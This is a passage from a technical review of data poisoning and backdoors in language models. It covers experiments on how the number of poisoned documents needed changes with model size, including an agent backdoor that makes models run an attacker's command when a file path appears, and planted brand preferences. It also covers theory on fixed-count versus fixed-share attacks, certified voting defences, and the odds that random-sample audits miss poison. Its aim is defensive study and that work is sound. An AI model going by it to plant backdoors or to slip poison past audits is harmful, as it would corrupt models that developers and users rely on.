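| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5%) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4%) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7%) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0%) | 1.8% |

Counting an attack as successful if any of 32 attempts works is reasonable for an attacker who gets many chances, but it overstates the backdoor's reliability. On a single attempt, the largest model produced the command about half the time. The size trend does not depend on this scoring. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's rate is 7 times the smallest's on the 32-attempt measure and more than 70 times on single attempts.

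For the file-path trigger, this is fairly good evidence that larger models need less poison. If the required level is 50% on the 32-attempt measure, the 4-billion-parameter model passed it in every run, while the smallest model stayed well below it with the same poison. All of the models could still need a very large number of poisoned documents. At about 200 tokens per document, a rate of 0.1% means roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish.

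The documents' content mattered at least as much as the model's size. The results above come from documents that described the attacker's rule in ordinary prose. When the poisoned documents were example conversations instead, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged only 3.2% on the file-path trigger after all post-training.

### Smaller amounts of poison

The study's summary reports the 92% alongside the statement that attack success stays above zero at a poison rate of 0.0005%, but the two results come from different triggers. The low-rate result comes from a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model, with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string as the trigger. The agent produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and on 0.07% of single attempts (about 22 of 32,000). It never did so on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect looks real, though it is tiny.

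Further runs used smaller datasets for the smaller models. These are the final 32-attempt rates for the rare string, with one run per cell.

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

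The paper states that ASR rises steadily with model size in every configuration, but in the bottom row ASR is far higher for the middle model than for the largest. More oddly, the middle model's 20.8% is more than double the highest ASR from three runs in which a model of the same size saw ten times as many poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens. Chance variation between runs or the smaller amount of clean text could explain this, but one run isn't enough to distinguish them. The trend at 0.1% is better supported because it rests on three runs per size.

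With the file-path trigger, 250 documents also gave 0% at all three sizes. That number was enough to cause gibberish in an untuned model, but not enough to cause this behaviour after post-training. However, these documents were much shorter, so 2,500 of them are closer in tokens to Souly and colleagues' 250. With 2,500, the file-path trigger still gave 0% in the two smaller models after the final stage, and nobody tested that amount in the largest.

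### Brand preferences that faded in larger models

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* studied a different kind of poison, short texts with no trigger that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and then gave them clean SFT on chat and safety data. They scored each model without having it generate text, by comparing the probability it assigned to a statement favouring the attacker's brand with the probability it assigned to the same statement with the brand names swapped.

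The table compares models poisoned at a rate of 0.1% with clean models of the same size. It shows how many percentage points more often the poisoned models preferred the attacker's brand. The amounts of poison are calculated from that rate and the roughly 40 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Poisoned tokens | Shift before SFT | Shift after SFT | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
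| 150 million | 6 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 10 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 28 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 52 million | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Before SFT, the effect was about the same at every model size. But here a fixed poisoning rate gave larger models more poisoned data, with the largest receiving 20 times as much as the smallest. The shift also seems to level off near 20 points. In the largest model, cutting the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% only lowered the shift from 19.0 to 18.7 points. The similar results across sizes are therefore weak evidence about whether size matters.

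A better comparison is between models that saw similar numbers of poisoned tokens. The 65-million-parameter model saw nearly as many as the 709-million-parameter model when the larger model's poisoning rate was a tenth of the smaller model's.

| Poisoned tokens | 65 million parameters: before SFT; after | 709 million parameters: before SFT; after |
|---|---|---|
| about 270,000 | 9.5; 5.5 | 11.1; 1.5 |
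| about 2.7 million | 18.6; 7.4 | 17.6; 2.7 |

When both models received the same amount of poison, they shifted by similar amounts before SFT, although the larger one had trained on eleven times as much clean text. This resembles Souly and colleagues' result and has the same weakness, because model size and clean data again increased together. After SFT, the larger model kept much less of the shift in both rows. A larger dose of poison in the larger models therefore doesn't explain the decline with size.

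The decline also appeared with two other formats of poisoned text. In the least conspicuous format, the shift after SFT fell from 9.0 points in the smallest model to about zero in the two largest. The exact order of the larger models means little, because each score is based on only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three brand pairs. Some of the apparent loss after SFT may also come from a change in test format, because the researchers tested each untuned model in the format of its own poison and each tuned model in a chat format.

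### Why the two trends differ

The agent and brand-preference results show opposite trends with model size, even without calculating how much of each effect survived post-training. After post-training, the file-path backdoor's rate rose from 13% to 93% as models grew, with the same amount of poison. The brand shift fell from 7.4 points to 2.6 as models grew, with 20 times more poison.

The range of sizes may be part of the explanation, since the two studies overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Most of the fall in the brand shift had happened by 709 million parameters, close to the size of the smallest agent. Small models may lose more of a poisoned behaviour as they grow, and larger ones may then lose less, but no study has followed one behaviour across the whole range.

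The behaviours differ too. The brand preference, like Draganov and colleagues' attack, had no trigger, so nothing separated it from clean training on ordinary questions. If larger models learn more from each example, they should also learn more from clean ones, and the same SFT might overwrite more of a preference in them. This would fit both results, but Zhang and colleagues' findings count against it as a full explanation. They planted brand and factual preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and the preferences were still measurable after SFT and DPO, with no clear trend by size. The later brand study took its three brand pairs from Zhang and colleagues.

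Scoring makes the comparison harder still. The agent had to write out a working command, and before SFT it rarely did, because it had not yet learned the chat format. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% before SFT and 92.0% after it. There is no meaningful starting value from which to calculate how much survived. The later stages changed little at any size: between SFT and the end of reinforcement learning, the rate went from 14.2% to 13.1% in the smallest model and from 55.9% to 51.9% in the middle one. The gap between sizes was therefore already there after SFT. The researchers suggest that larger models carry the association through post-training better, but they may simply have learned it better in pretraining. (General damage to a model's predictions also grew with size in Halder and colleagues' pretraining runs, which involved no post-training.)

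The content of the clean training could also matter. About half of the agents' main SFT data taught them to use a computer terminal, which gave them practice producing output in the format the attacker wanted. Chat and safety examples don't reinforce a brand preference in this way.

A low score after SFT also doesn't prove the poison has gone. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on data that left out some of its rules. The models quickly stopped using the missing rules, but their internal representations of those rules faded much more slowly. Natural-language experiments gave similar results. Larger models might therefore suppress a brand preference more quickly without forgetting it any faster. The brand study can't confirm this because it measured only output probabilities. Why SFT reduced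 the measured preference more in larger models remains unexplained.

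## Why a count can matter more than a share

Adding clean data to a training set lowers the share of poisoned examples, but it protects the model only if training on that data undoes some of the poison's effect. So the less the model forgets between one poisoned example and the next, the more the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

### Learning and forgetting in a single weight

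In this illustrative model, which doesn't describe any real network, a single weight w holds the whole backdoor. The weight starts at zero, and the attack works once w passes some threshold. Training takes T steps.

- At every step, w shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ stands for all forgetting, whatever its cause.
- At each of k poisoned steps, w also grows by ηg, where g is the strength of the poison's push.

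If the k poisoned steps are evenly spaced, they lie T/k steps apart. Take the last one to be the final step of training. By then, a push made j poisoned steps earlier has shrunk to about e^(−ja/k) of its size, where a = ηλT measures the forgetting over the whole run. Adding up the pushes gives a geometric series:

w ≈ ηg × (1 + e^(−a/k) + e^(−2a/k) + ...) = ηg × (1 − e^(−a)) / (1 − e^(−a/k))

For any small x, 1 − e^(−x) is close to x, and this gives two simple limits.

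1. When a is small, the numerator is about a and the denominator about a/k, so w ≈ ηgk. The length of training has dropped out, and only the count matters.
2. When a is large but a/k is small, the numerator is about 1, so w ≈ ηgk/a = gk/(λT). The weight now depends on k/T, the share of steps that contain poison. In a single pass with a fixed batch size, that share is proportional to the poison rate.

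The table shows how many poisoned steps it takes to reach w = 50ηg, the level that 50 steps would reach without forgetting. The training run in each row is ten times as long as the one above.

| Total forgetting (a) | Poisoned steps needed |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 52 |
| 1 | 79 |
| 10 | 495 |
| 100 | 4,950 |

The same system needs a fixed count when training is short and a fixed share when training is long. An experiment that covers only the first two rows would show a fixed count but would provide no evidence about the last two.

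The largest Llama runs of Souly and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 and 3,125 updates. Weight decay shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every update, and a common setting is λ = 0.01. With that setting, a = 0.00005 × 0.01 × 3,125 ≈ 0.0016, and 50 poisoned steps leave a weight of 49.96ηg, so forgetting has removed less than 0.1% of their effect. At this learning rate, a would reach 1 only after two million updates, or 64 million examples in batches of 32.

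### Where the illustration breaks down

Weight decay is one cause of forgetting, but the evidence suggests that clean updates also overwrite the backdoor. When Llama was trained on all the poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, its attack success rate (ASR) fell to nearly zero, even though weight decay with a = 0.0016 would have shrunk the weight by only 0.16%.

If this clean training instead removed 90% of the weight, then a is about 2.3 and λ is about 15. With that much forgetting, the shuffled experiments should have needed about 2.5 times as many poisoned examples at 100,000 examples as at 1,000. But the measured curves nearly coincided, so no single value of λ fits both results.

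The assumption most likely to be wrong is that every poisoned example pushes the model by the same amount, g. Another poisoned example probably changes the model little once it gives the attacker's answer with confidence, and more if clean training has weakened the behaviour. Poisoned examples scattered through training would then keep restoring the backdoor, while adding more at the start would do little to make it last. This would help explain why the effect of early poison faded however much of it there was.

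The illustration also gets the learning rate wrong. For small a it predicts that a sixteenfold cut in η raises the count sixteenfold, but in the German-answer task the count rose only 4.5-fold. Wan and colleagues provide another test. In their main attack, ASR was 92.8% after ten passes through the data. Stopping after two passes, which should leave a fifth of the weight, brought it down to 21.4%. Keeping ten passes but cutting the learning rate tenfold should leave only a tenth, yet ASR was higher, at 29.9%. (These changes also cost 4.5% and 8.0% of the model's ordinary accuracy.)

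Another simplification is that k is a number of steps, while an attacker counts poisoned examples. The smallest Llama set had 50 poisoned examples but only about 31 updates, so some updates included more than one. This wouldn't matter if two poisoned examples in a batch had twice the effect of one, but in the Pythia experiments, packing them together made each one less effective. A single weight also can't show how much of a trait is tied to the task and how much to the trigger. That requires something like Clarke and colleagues' two-feature regression.

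Weight decay seems to overstate forgetting in pretraining. Halder and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter model for 125,959 steps with a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.000383. This gives a ≈ 4.8 at the peak rate, or a little over half that after accounting for the falling learning rate. At either value, the illustration implies that the poison rate should already matter. If Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs used similar settings, that is hard to reconcile with their near-constant 250 documents. The illustration therefore shows how both hypotheses can arise, but we can't use weight decay to determine where one gives way to the other.

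### General damage follows the share

Clean examples directly counteract a general decline in quality. Halder and colleagues prove that, under smooth conditions, this decline grows with the square of the poison rate ε.

One parameter, θ, is enough to show the argument. Let the clean loss be ½hθ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and let the loss on poisoned examples have slope s in θ. If a small share ε of the data is poisoned, training minimises roughly ½hθ² + εsθ, so θ settles at −εs/h. This shift is proportional to ε, but it raises the clean loss by only ½h(εs/h)² = ε²s²/(2h), because the clean loss is flat near its minimum.

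This result depends only on the share of examples that are poisoned. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the developer adds 100 times as much clean data, the damage falls about 10,000-fold.

Halder and colleagues fitted a power law, C × ε^p, to their pretraining runs on models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the exponent p was not a whole number. Their poisoned examples paired requests containing a trigger with answers in random text or French. This kind of poison installs backdoors, but the researchers used more of it than backdoor studies usually do.

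Their proof rules out a fractional exponent when the objective is smooth and training reaches a well-defined optimum, so at least one of these conditions must fail. Halder and colleagues suggest that the reason is finite training time. A model learns some directions in its parameter space much more slowly than others. Longer training leaves less of the clean task unlearned, and they model this remainder as T^(−β), where T is training time. But it also gives the poison more time to shift the slow directions, by an amount proportional to ε × T^γ. The two are equal when T = ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and the damage is then of order ε^(2β/(β+γ)). If β = 3 and γ = 1, the exponent p is 1.5. Their explanation depends on the hypothesis that real training stops near this point. It also requires many slow directions, for which they have some evidence from measurements on a model with 168 million parameters.

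They also solve a simplified regression exactly. When every feature has plenty of clean examples, those examples dilute the poison, but when each feature has only a few, there may be too little clean data to outweigh a poisoned example. In one version of the model, cutting the poison rate 100-fold reduces the damage 100-fold in the first case and only tenfold in the second. The damage therefore depends on how much clean data covers the feature the poison touches, as well as on the poison's share of the whole dataset. A backdoor's trigger is the extreme case because no clean examples contain it.

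An older paper, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017), also fits the pattern. It gives approximate upper bounds on the general damage poisoning can do to classifiers when the developer first removes outliers, and it measures the attacker's strength as a share of the data. With this simple defence in place, adding 3% poison could raise the error rate on film reviews from 12% to 23%, while classifiers trained on two image datasets held up well.

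Sensitivity to general damage also grew with model size in Halder and colleagues' runs. At the end of training, both C and p were higher in larger models. A higher C means more damage at a given rate, but a higher p means that damage drops faster as the rate falls. If a larger model had twice the C of a smaller one and a p of 1.2 instead of 1.0, it would have 26% more damage at a 10% poison rate but 20% less at 1%. The fits therefore don't imply that larger models are more fragile at the low rates typical of backdoor attacks.

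Training time may also confound the comparison of sizes. The training schedule lists 39.9 billion tokens for the largest model, twice what the stated formula gives, while the other sizes match the formula. Since C and p also change with training time, longer training could explain some of the largest model's difference.

### What the theory of backdoors assumes

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) proves the clearest fixed-count theorem, which concerns classifiers with two possible labels, such as spam filters. Suppose genuine emails never contain a certain watermark. A sufficiently flexible filter can learn the ordinary rule and also a second rule that anything with the watermark is harmless. The paper defines memorisation capacity as the number of sets of inputs absent from the clean data, such as emails with the watermark, that a type of classifier can label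 in any way while still labelling the clean data correctly.

If this capacity is zero for the triggers available to the attacker, no backdoor attack can succeed. If it is at least one, some attack succeeds with a number of poisoned examples on the order of:

(V + log(1/δ)) / f

Here f is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the chance that the whole attack fails. V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the classifier's flexibility. It is the largest number of points that the classifier can label in every possible combination.

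The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the theorem, which assumes that the developer's classifier fits every training example, including the poisoned ones. With enough poisoned examples, any classifier that fits them all will treat nearly every other input containing the trigger the same way. Clean examples don't contradict this because none of them contains the trigger.

The theorem doesn't cover a language model fine-tuned for one pass, because such a model doesn't fit its data perfectly. Even if it did apply, its formula would call for billions of poisoned examples where experiments needed tens, because V typically grows at least as fast as the number of parameters in a neural network. The formula gives a number that is sufficient for an attack, and real attacks can succeed with far fewer. The theorem therefore shows how the number needed can be independent of dataset size, but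 it doesn't provide a useful estimate of that number.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, state their bounds in terms of the poison rate, ρ. In the simplest case, where clean data never varies in the trigger's direction:

error on triggered inputs ≤ error on the whole poisoned mixture / ρ

Triggered inputs make up a share ρ of the mixture, so the backdoor's failure rate is at most the mixture's error divided by ρ. If the mixture's error is 0.1% and the poison rate is 1%, the backdoor fails at most 10% of the time. At a poison rate of 0.05%, the bound is 200%, which is too high to guarantee anything about the backdoor.

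A useless bound doesn't show that the attack fails, so this result doesn't establish that an attacker needs a fixed share. Since ρ equals k/N, if the mixture's error falls in proportion to 1/N as the dataset grows, N cancels out and the bound depends only on k. If the error falls with 1/√N, the attacker has to increase k in proportion to √N to keep the same guarantee. The inequality is therefore compatible with a fixed count or a slowly growing one, depending on how quickly the model learns. Wang, Kundu and colleagues leave open when an attack can succeed with a vanishing share of poison, but they conjecture that it depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm.

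They also extend one theorem to generative models, again for a trigger that lies in a direction absent from the clean data. They tested this on a small model that draws handwritten digits, which is quite different from a language model.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, took up the question of a vanishing share. They prove that one poisoned example can be enough for linear models and for a common type of neural network, even if the attacker has seen none of the other training examples. The catch is in how strong that example has to be. For a linear classifier, its length r must satisfy:

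r > ½ × (NτR + √(N²τ²R² + 4/c))

R is the greatest length of any clean example, c is a training setting, and τ limits how far clean examples may overlap with the poison's direction. With R = 1, c = 1 and τ = 0.01, the single poisoned example must be about 10 times as long as the longest clean one when the dataset size N is 1,000, and about 1,000 times as long when N is 100,000. One example is still enough, but its required length grows almost in proportion to the dataset. If the overlap is exactly zero, the required length does not depend on N, and a length just over 1 is enough.

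Peinemann and colleagues found that much weaker examples worked on real datasets, including one of spam emails. Even so, an attacker can't make a text example 1,000 times stronger, and has to write more examples instead. The theorem applies to language models only qualitatively, in that clean data counteracts a backdoor to the extent that it overlaps with the trigger.

None of these theorems implies anything like the log log N growth in the curves Souly and colleagues fitted to their measurements, and no theory yet explains that growth.

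### Guarantees stated as a count

The discussion so far assumes that the developer trains in the ordinary way, with no defence against poisoning. Wang, Levine and Feizi cite theoretical work by Gao and colleagues suggesting that a defence is possible whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the dataset. With the right defence, a fixed count of 50 or 250 would then be harmless in a large enough dataset.

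Certified defences turn this into a guarantee for individual predictions. The best-known one, Deep Partition Aggregation, splits the training set into S separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. An altered training example belongs to only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes, no change to k examples can alter the outcome. With 500 models, a vote of 400 to 60 is safe against any set of up to 169 altered examples.

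This design tolerates poisoning up to a fixed share of the dataset. If a model needs n examples to learn the task, N examples provide N/n parts, and a unanimous vote survives the corruption of almost half of them. The design therefore tolerates about N/(2n) poisoned examples, a number that grows in proportion to the dataset. According to Wang, Levine and Feizi's lethal dose conjecture, no defence can do better by more than a constant factor. The tolerated number also rises when models need fewer examples to learn the task. Wang, Levine and Feizi doubled the guaranteed count on one image dataset and tripled it on another by using image transformations that let each model learn more from its part.

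Text is harder to certify than images because changing one word affects every word after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the models vote on each token before any of them generates the next one. They distinguish a guarantee that no token will change from a weaker guarantee that a particular harmful output will not appear.

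Their largest experiment taught a 1-billion-parameter model to choose among 150 software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each part, and had the copies vote. For the median test case, an attacker would have had to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different tool. This guarantees only that the choice stays the same, not that it is correct. The voting system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Training only the last three layers made this about six times faster but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

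For preference data, Ghitu and Wicker split the dataset into 20 parts and used DPO to train a model of 1 to 4 billion parameters on each. When the 20 models vote on an answer token, no guarantee for that token can cover more than nine altered comparisons, however large the dataset is. Against nine altered comparisons, their basic method could rule out a given harmful continuation for only 8 or 9 tokens on average. Sanderson and colleagues' attack on DPO needed about 640 reversed comparisons, so these guarantees don't cover known attacks.

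Voting nonetheless worked much better than the guarantee required. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons with Fu and colleagues' attack, which makes a model mention a chosen name. In the most vulnerable case, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% against a single model to 5.7% against the vote. The vote may have overruled occasional mentions of the name by individual models. The attack may also have been weaker because each of the 20 models saw only a twentieth as many poisoned comparisons, at the same 10% rate, which would matter if the count matters under DPO. Testing one of the 20 models alone would help to separate these explanations.

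Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the threats that remain open. They calculate each guarantee for a particular prompt, so high guarantees on ordinary prompts don't extend to prompts that contain an unknown trigger.

### Why larger models might need fewer examples

In the single-weight illustration, a larger model could need fewer poisoned examples because each one moves the weight more, because the model forgets less, or because the threshold is lower. Researchers have some evidence on each.

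The first possible explanation is sample efficiency. Souly and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger models learn more from each example, which could be why the larger Qwen model needed fewer poisoned examples than the smaller one. But larger models should also learn more from each clean example. A developer who uses voting could then make each part smaller, which should help according to the N/(2n) formula.

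A larger model may need fewer poisoned examples when the behaviour requires skill. A model that can already write a working command only has to learn when to do so, while a weaker model has to learn the command as well. This fits the results for the pretrained agents, whose success rate on the attacker's command rose steeply with size, and for the attack that made models repeat their prompts. It also fits the finding that small and large Llama models showed no clear difference in learning to answer "Sure", which both could do from the start. However, these comparisons come from different studies, and none varied only the difficulty of the behaviour.

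Experiments on persistence don't support the idea that larger models forget a trigger less during clean training. In coding agents, the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning showed no steady trend with size, and larger models kept less of a planted brand preference. The argument for less forgetting comes mainly from geometry. Peinemann and colleagues rely on the fact that a random direction overlaps less with any given example as the number of dimensions, d, rises, typically in proportion to 1/√d. If d is a language model's internal width, going from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to the 70-billion-parameter version doubles d and cuts the typical overlap by about 30%, so clean training would disturb the trigger less.

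Spare capacity is the explanation closest to Manoj and Blum's theory, but the theory doesn't predict that larger models need fewer poisoned examples. Capacity beyond what one backdoor needs lets a model hold several at once, and the sufficient number of poisoned examples rises with V. Models with half a billion parameters can already hold a backdoor, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't limit them.

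The number of parameters the training can change may matter more. In the Qwen comparison, the smaller model learned the backdoor less well when it had fewer trainable parameters, so some of the larger model's advantage may come from the fine-tuning method.

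## What a random-sample audit can detect

Before training, a developer can have reviewers read a random sample of the dataset and reject the whole set if they find poison. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data, reading a few thousand examples is enough for a dataset of any size. But if the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, reviewers have to read a fixed percentage of the dataset, which for the largest recent ones means hundreds of thousands of examples or more.

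### The chance of missing all the poison

Suppose reviewers read s examples from a set of N, of which k are poisoned, and recognise every poisoned example they read. They could draw C(N, s) different samples, where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from N. Of these samples, C(N − k, s) contain no poison. All samples are equally likely, so the chance of missing every poisoned example is:

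P(miss) = C(N − k, s) / C(N, s) ≈ (1 − s/N)^k

The approximation treats the poisoned examples as independent. Each one has a chance of 1 − s/N of being left out of the sample, and the audit fails only if all k are left out. For a sample of 3 from a set of 10 with 2 poisoned examples, the exact chance of failure is 56/120, or 47%, and the approximation gives 49%. For sets of many thousands, the two figures are almost identical.

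To have a 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned example, the reviewers need P(miss) to be 0.05. Solving for the share they have to read gives:

s/N = 1 − 0.05^(1/k) ≈ 3/k

The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The exact expression comes to 1.2% of the dataset for k = 250, 5.8% for k = 50 and 26% for k = 10. (The shortcut 3/k is too high when k is as small as 10.)

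Multiplying the share of the dataset that reviewers must read by the dataset's size, N, gives the number of examples they must read, s ≈ 3N/k, where k is the number of poisoned examples. If k is fixed, s grows in proportion to N. If a fixed share p of the dataset is poisoned, then k = pN, and reviewers must read about 3/p examples whatever the dataset's size. The table compares the two cases for 95% detection.

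| Examples in the set (N) | Readings needed with 50 poisoned examples | Readings needed with 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 580 | 2,600 |
| 100,000 | 5,800 | 2,950 |
| 1,000,000 | 58,000 | 2,990 |

The last column is slightly lower at 10,000 because the sample is a quarter of the dataset. If the poison budget grew with the square root of dataset size, auditing a dataset 100 times as large would require reading ten times as many examples.

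Developers often decide in advance how many examples to read. A team that reads 1,000 random examples from a set of 10,000 has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of 50 poisoned examples. With the same 50 poisoned examples, the chance falls to 39.5% in a set of 100,000 and to about 5% in a set of a million.

All of this assumes that the developer rejects the whole dataset, or at least investigates it thoroughly, after finding one poisoned example. Deleting only the poisoned examples in the sample would achieve very little, because a 5.8% sample contains about three of the 50 on average, and about 47 would remain.

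### Real datasets

Recent post-training datasets vary greatly in size. The Portuguese-language models in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) used 28,437 preference pairs. *Closing the Data Loop* (2026) filtered large pools of public data down to two mixtures of 100,000 and 500,000 examples. According to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), the open Tülu 3 collection has 939,000 SFT records and NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron collection has more than 40 million. The Amazon model in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained on 9,014,929 SFT samples. Even small models can have large datasets. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) gives about 3.16 million SFT samples for a model with 0.3 billion parameters.

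| Dataset | Examples | Readings to find one of 50 | Readings to find one of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucano 2, preference pairs | 28,437 | 1,650 | 340 |
| ODA-Mixture-100k | 100,000 | 5,800 | 1,200 |
| ODA-Mixture-500k | 500,000 | 29,000 | 6,000 |
| Tülu 3, SFT | 939,000 | 55,000 | 11,000 |
| MNN-Pocket, SFT | 3.16 million | 184,000 | 38,000 |
| Rufus-Air, SFT | 9.01 million | 524,000 | 107,000 |
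| Llama-Nemotron | over 40 million | over 2.3 million | over 470,000 |

A small team could audit the smallest sets in a few days or weeks. Auditing Rufus-Air would be a major project because its examples are long, averaging about 4,900 tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly a quarter of an hour for each one, so reading 524,000 of them would take about 131,000 hours. The audit would cost between $3.7 million and $11.8 million at the $28 to $90 an hour that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) paid their annotators in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

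Chang and colleagues faced a search of about this size when they wanted to remove training examples that repeated problems from the mathematics and knowledge tests they would later use to score the model. They confirmed 58 such examples in about nine million. A random sample of 3,000 would have had a 2% chance of including even one. They found the examples by automatically comparing the data with the test problems and then checking the closest matches by hand, but someone looking for poison usually has no such text to compare against.

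A developer with more data than they need can also make poisoning harder by discarding some at random. If they keep 100,000 examples out of a million, about five of 50 poisoned examples will remain, far fewer than were used in any SFT attack on ordinary language models described so far. To have 50 left, the attacker would have to plant about 500, and reviewers could find one of those by reading 0.6% of the original million. This protection works only because the attack depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, which random discarding doesn't change.

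### Imperfect reviewers

Reviewers may read a poisoned example and see nothing wrong with it. If they recognise one with probability d, each poisoned example has a chance of ds/N of being both read and recognised, so the formula becomes:

P(miss) ≈ (1 − ds/N)^k

An audit of s examples at recognition rate d therefore detects as much as a perfect audit of ds examples. At d = 20%, the share that reviewers have to read rises fivefold, from 5.8% to 29% for k = 50 and from 1.2% to 6% for k = 250. For k = 10 it would be 129%, which is impossible. Reviewers who read the entire dataset would have only an 89% chance of recognising at least one of the ten poisoned examples. With 50 poisoned examples, reading the entire dataset is also not enough if d is below 5.8%.

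The formula also assumes that recognising one poisoned example is independent of recognising the next, which is optimistic. An attacker's examples usually share a trigger and a behaviour, so a reviewer who overlooks the first is likely to overlook the others. In the extreme case, a recognition rate of 20% might mean that one reviewer in five always spots the poison and the other four never do. A single reviewer picked at random from that group would then have at most a 20% chance of finding it, however much they read. Adding reviewers with different backgrounds would help more than having one reviewer read more examples.

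Reviewers may also flag clean examples by mistake. If they did so for one clean example in 1,000, they would raise about six false alarms in 5,800 readings, and a rule of rejecting the dataset at the first flag would reject nearly every clean dataset. Tolerating one flag doesn't solve this, and reviewers would have to read 9.1% of the data instead of 5.8% to be 95% sure of finding at least two of 50 poisoned examples. It makes more sense to have someone re-examine each flagged example before deciding whether to reject the dataset.

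In preference data, honest disagreement makes poisoned examples hard to recognize even when the sample includes them. Sanderson and colleagues' DPO attack on Anthropic's harmless-base exceeded a 90% attack success rate with 638 reversed comparisons out of 42,537. By the arithmetic above, a sample of 200 comparisons has a 95% chance of including at least one reversed comparison, and would include three on average. But *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's paper on how it collected the data, reports that its researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. An auditor with the same rate of agreement would dispute about 70 honest labels in the sample, and the three reversed ones would look much like those.

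### Acceptance sampling in industry

Manufacturers have used audits of this kind for about a century to decide whether to accept a shipment. The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* describes a sampling plan by the size of the lot, the size of the sample, and the acceptance number c, which is the largest number of defective items a buyer will allow in the sample and still accept the lot. An audit that rejects a dataset for a single poisoned example is a zero-acceptance plan, with c = 0.

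The chance of missing every defect follows the same formula in both settings, but the usual advice differs. Factories once commonly inspected a fixed percentage of each lot, which the textbook calls a mistake. If 4% of items are defective and a lot is accepted only when a 10% sample contains no defects (c = 0), 81% of lots of 50 are accepted but fewer than 2% of lots of 1,000, because the smaller lots contain two defective items and the larger ones contain 40. The textbook recommends inspecting a fixed number of items instead, which gives nearly the same protection for lots of any size.

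The old practice of sampling a fixed percentage of each lot is the right one against an attacker who needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. If every lot contained exactly two defective items, a 10% sample would accept about 81% of lots whether they held 50 items or 1,000, while a fixed sample of five would miss the defects in 99% of the larger lots. The textbook's advice depends on the assumption that defects occur randomly at some rate.

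The same assumption limits a well-known shortcut, the rule of three. If an auditor finds no defects in n readings, they can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1% after 3,000 readings. This is useful to a manufacturer, for whom a 0.1% defect rate means one bad item in a thousand at any scale. But a dataset of a million examples could still contain nearly 1,000 poisoned ones, about 20 times as many as some attacks need. SAE International's *Zero Acceptance Number Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes*, a standard for demanding customers, measures quality in defective parts per million. A rate of 50 parts per million would be good quality for many products, but in a dataset of a million examples it means 50 poisoned ones, which is enough for some attacks.

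Inspection gives a supplier who has to take back rejected lots a reason to make fewer defective items, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* points out, but it gives an attacker a reason to use as few poisoned examples as will work. Suppose reviewers always read 3,000 examples from sets of a million. They would find poison 14% of the time if the attacker used 50 examples, 53% of the time with 250, and almost 90% of the time with 750, the fewest that worked in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments on an agent. A modest audit therefore protects much better against behaviours that take many poisoned examples to install than against those that take few.

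Levinson (2018), writing for manufacturers, considers zero-acceptance plans practical when the supplier is extremely confident in the quality of its product. A developer worried about poisoning can't rely on that confidence, because the attacker may be the supplier or someone who works for it.

### A sampling rule in force

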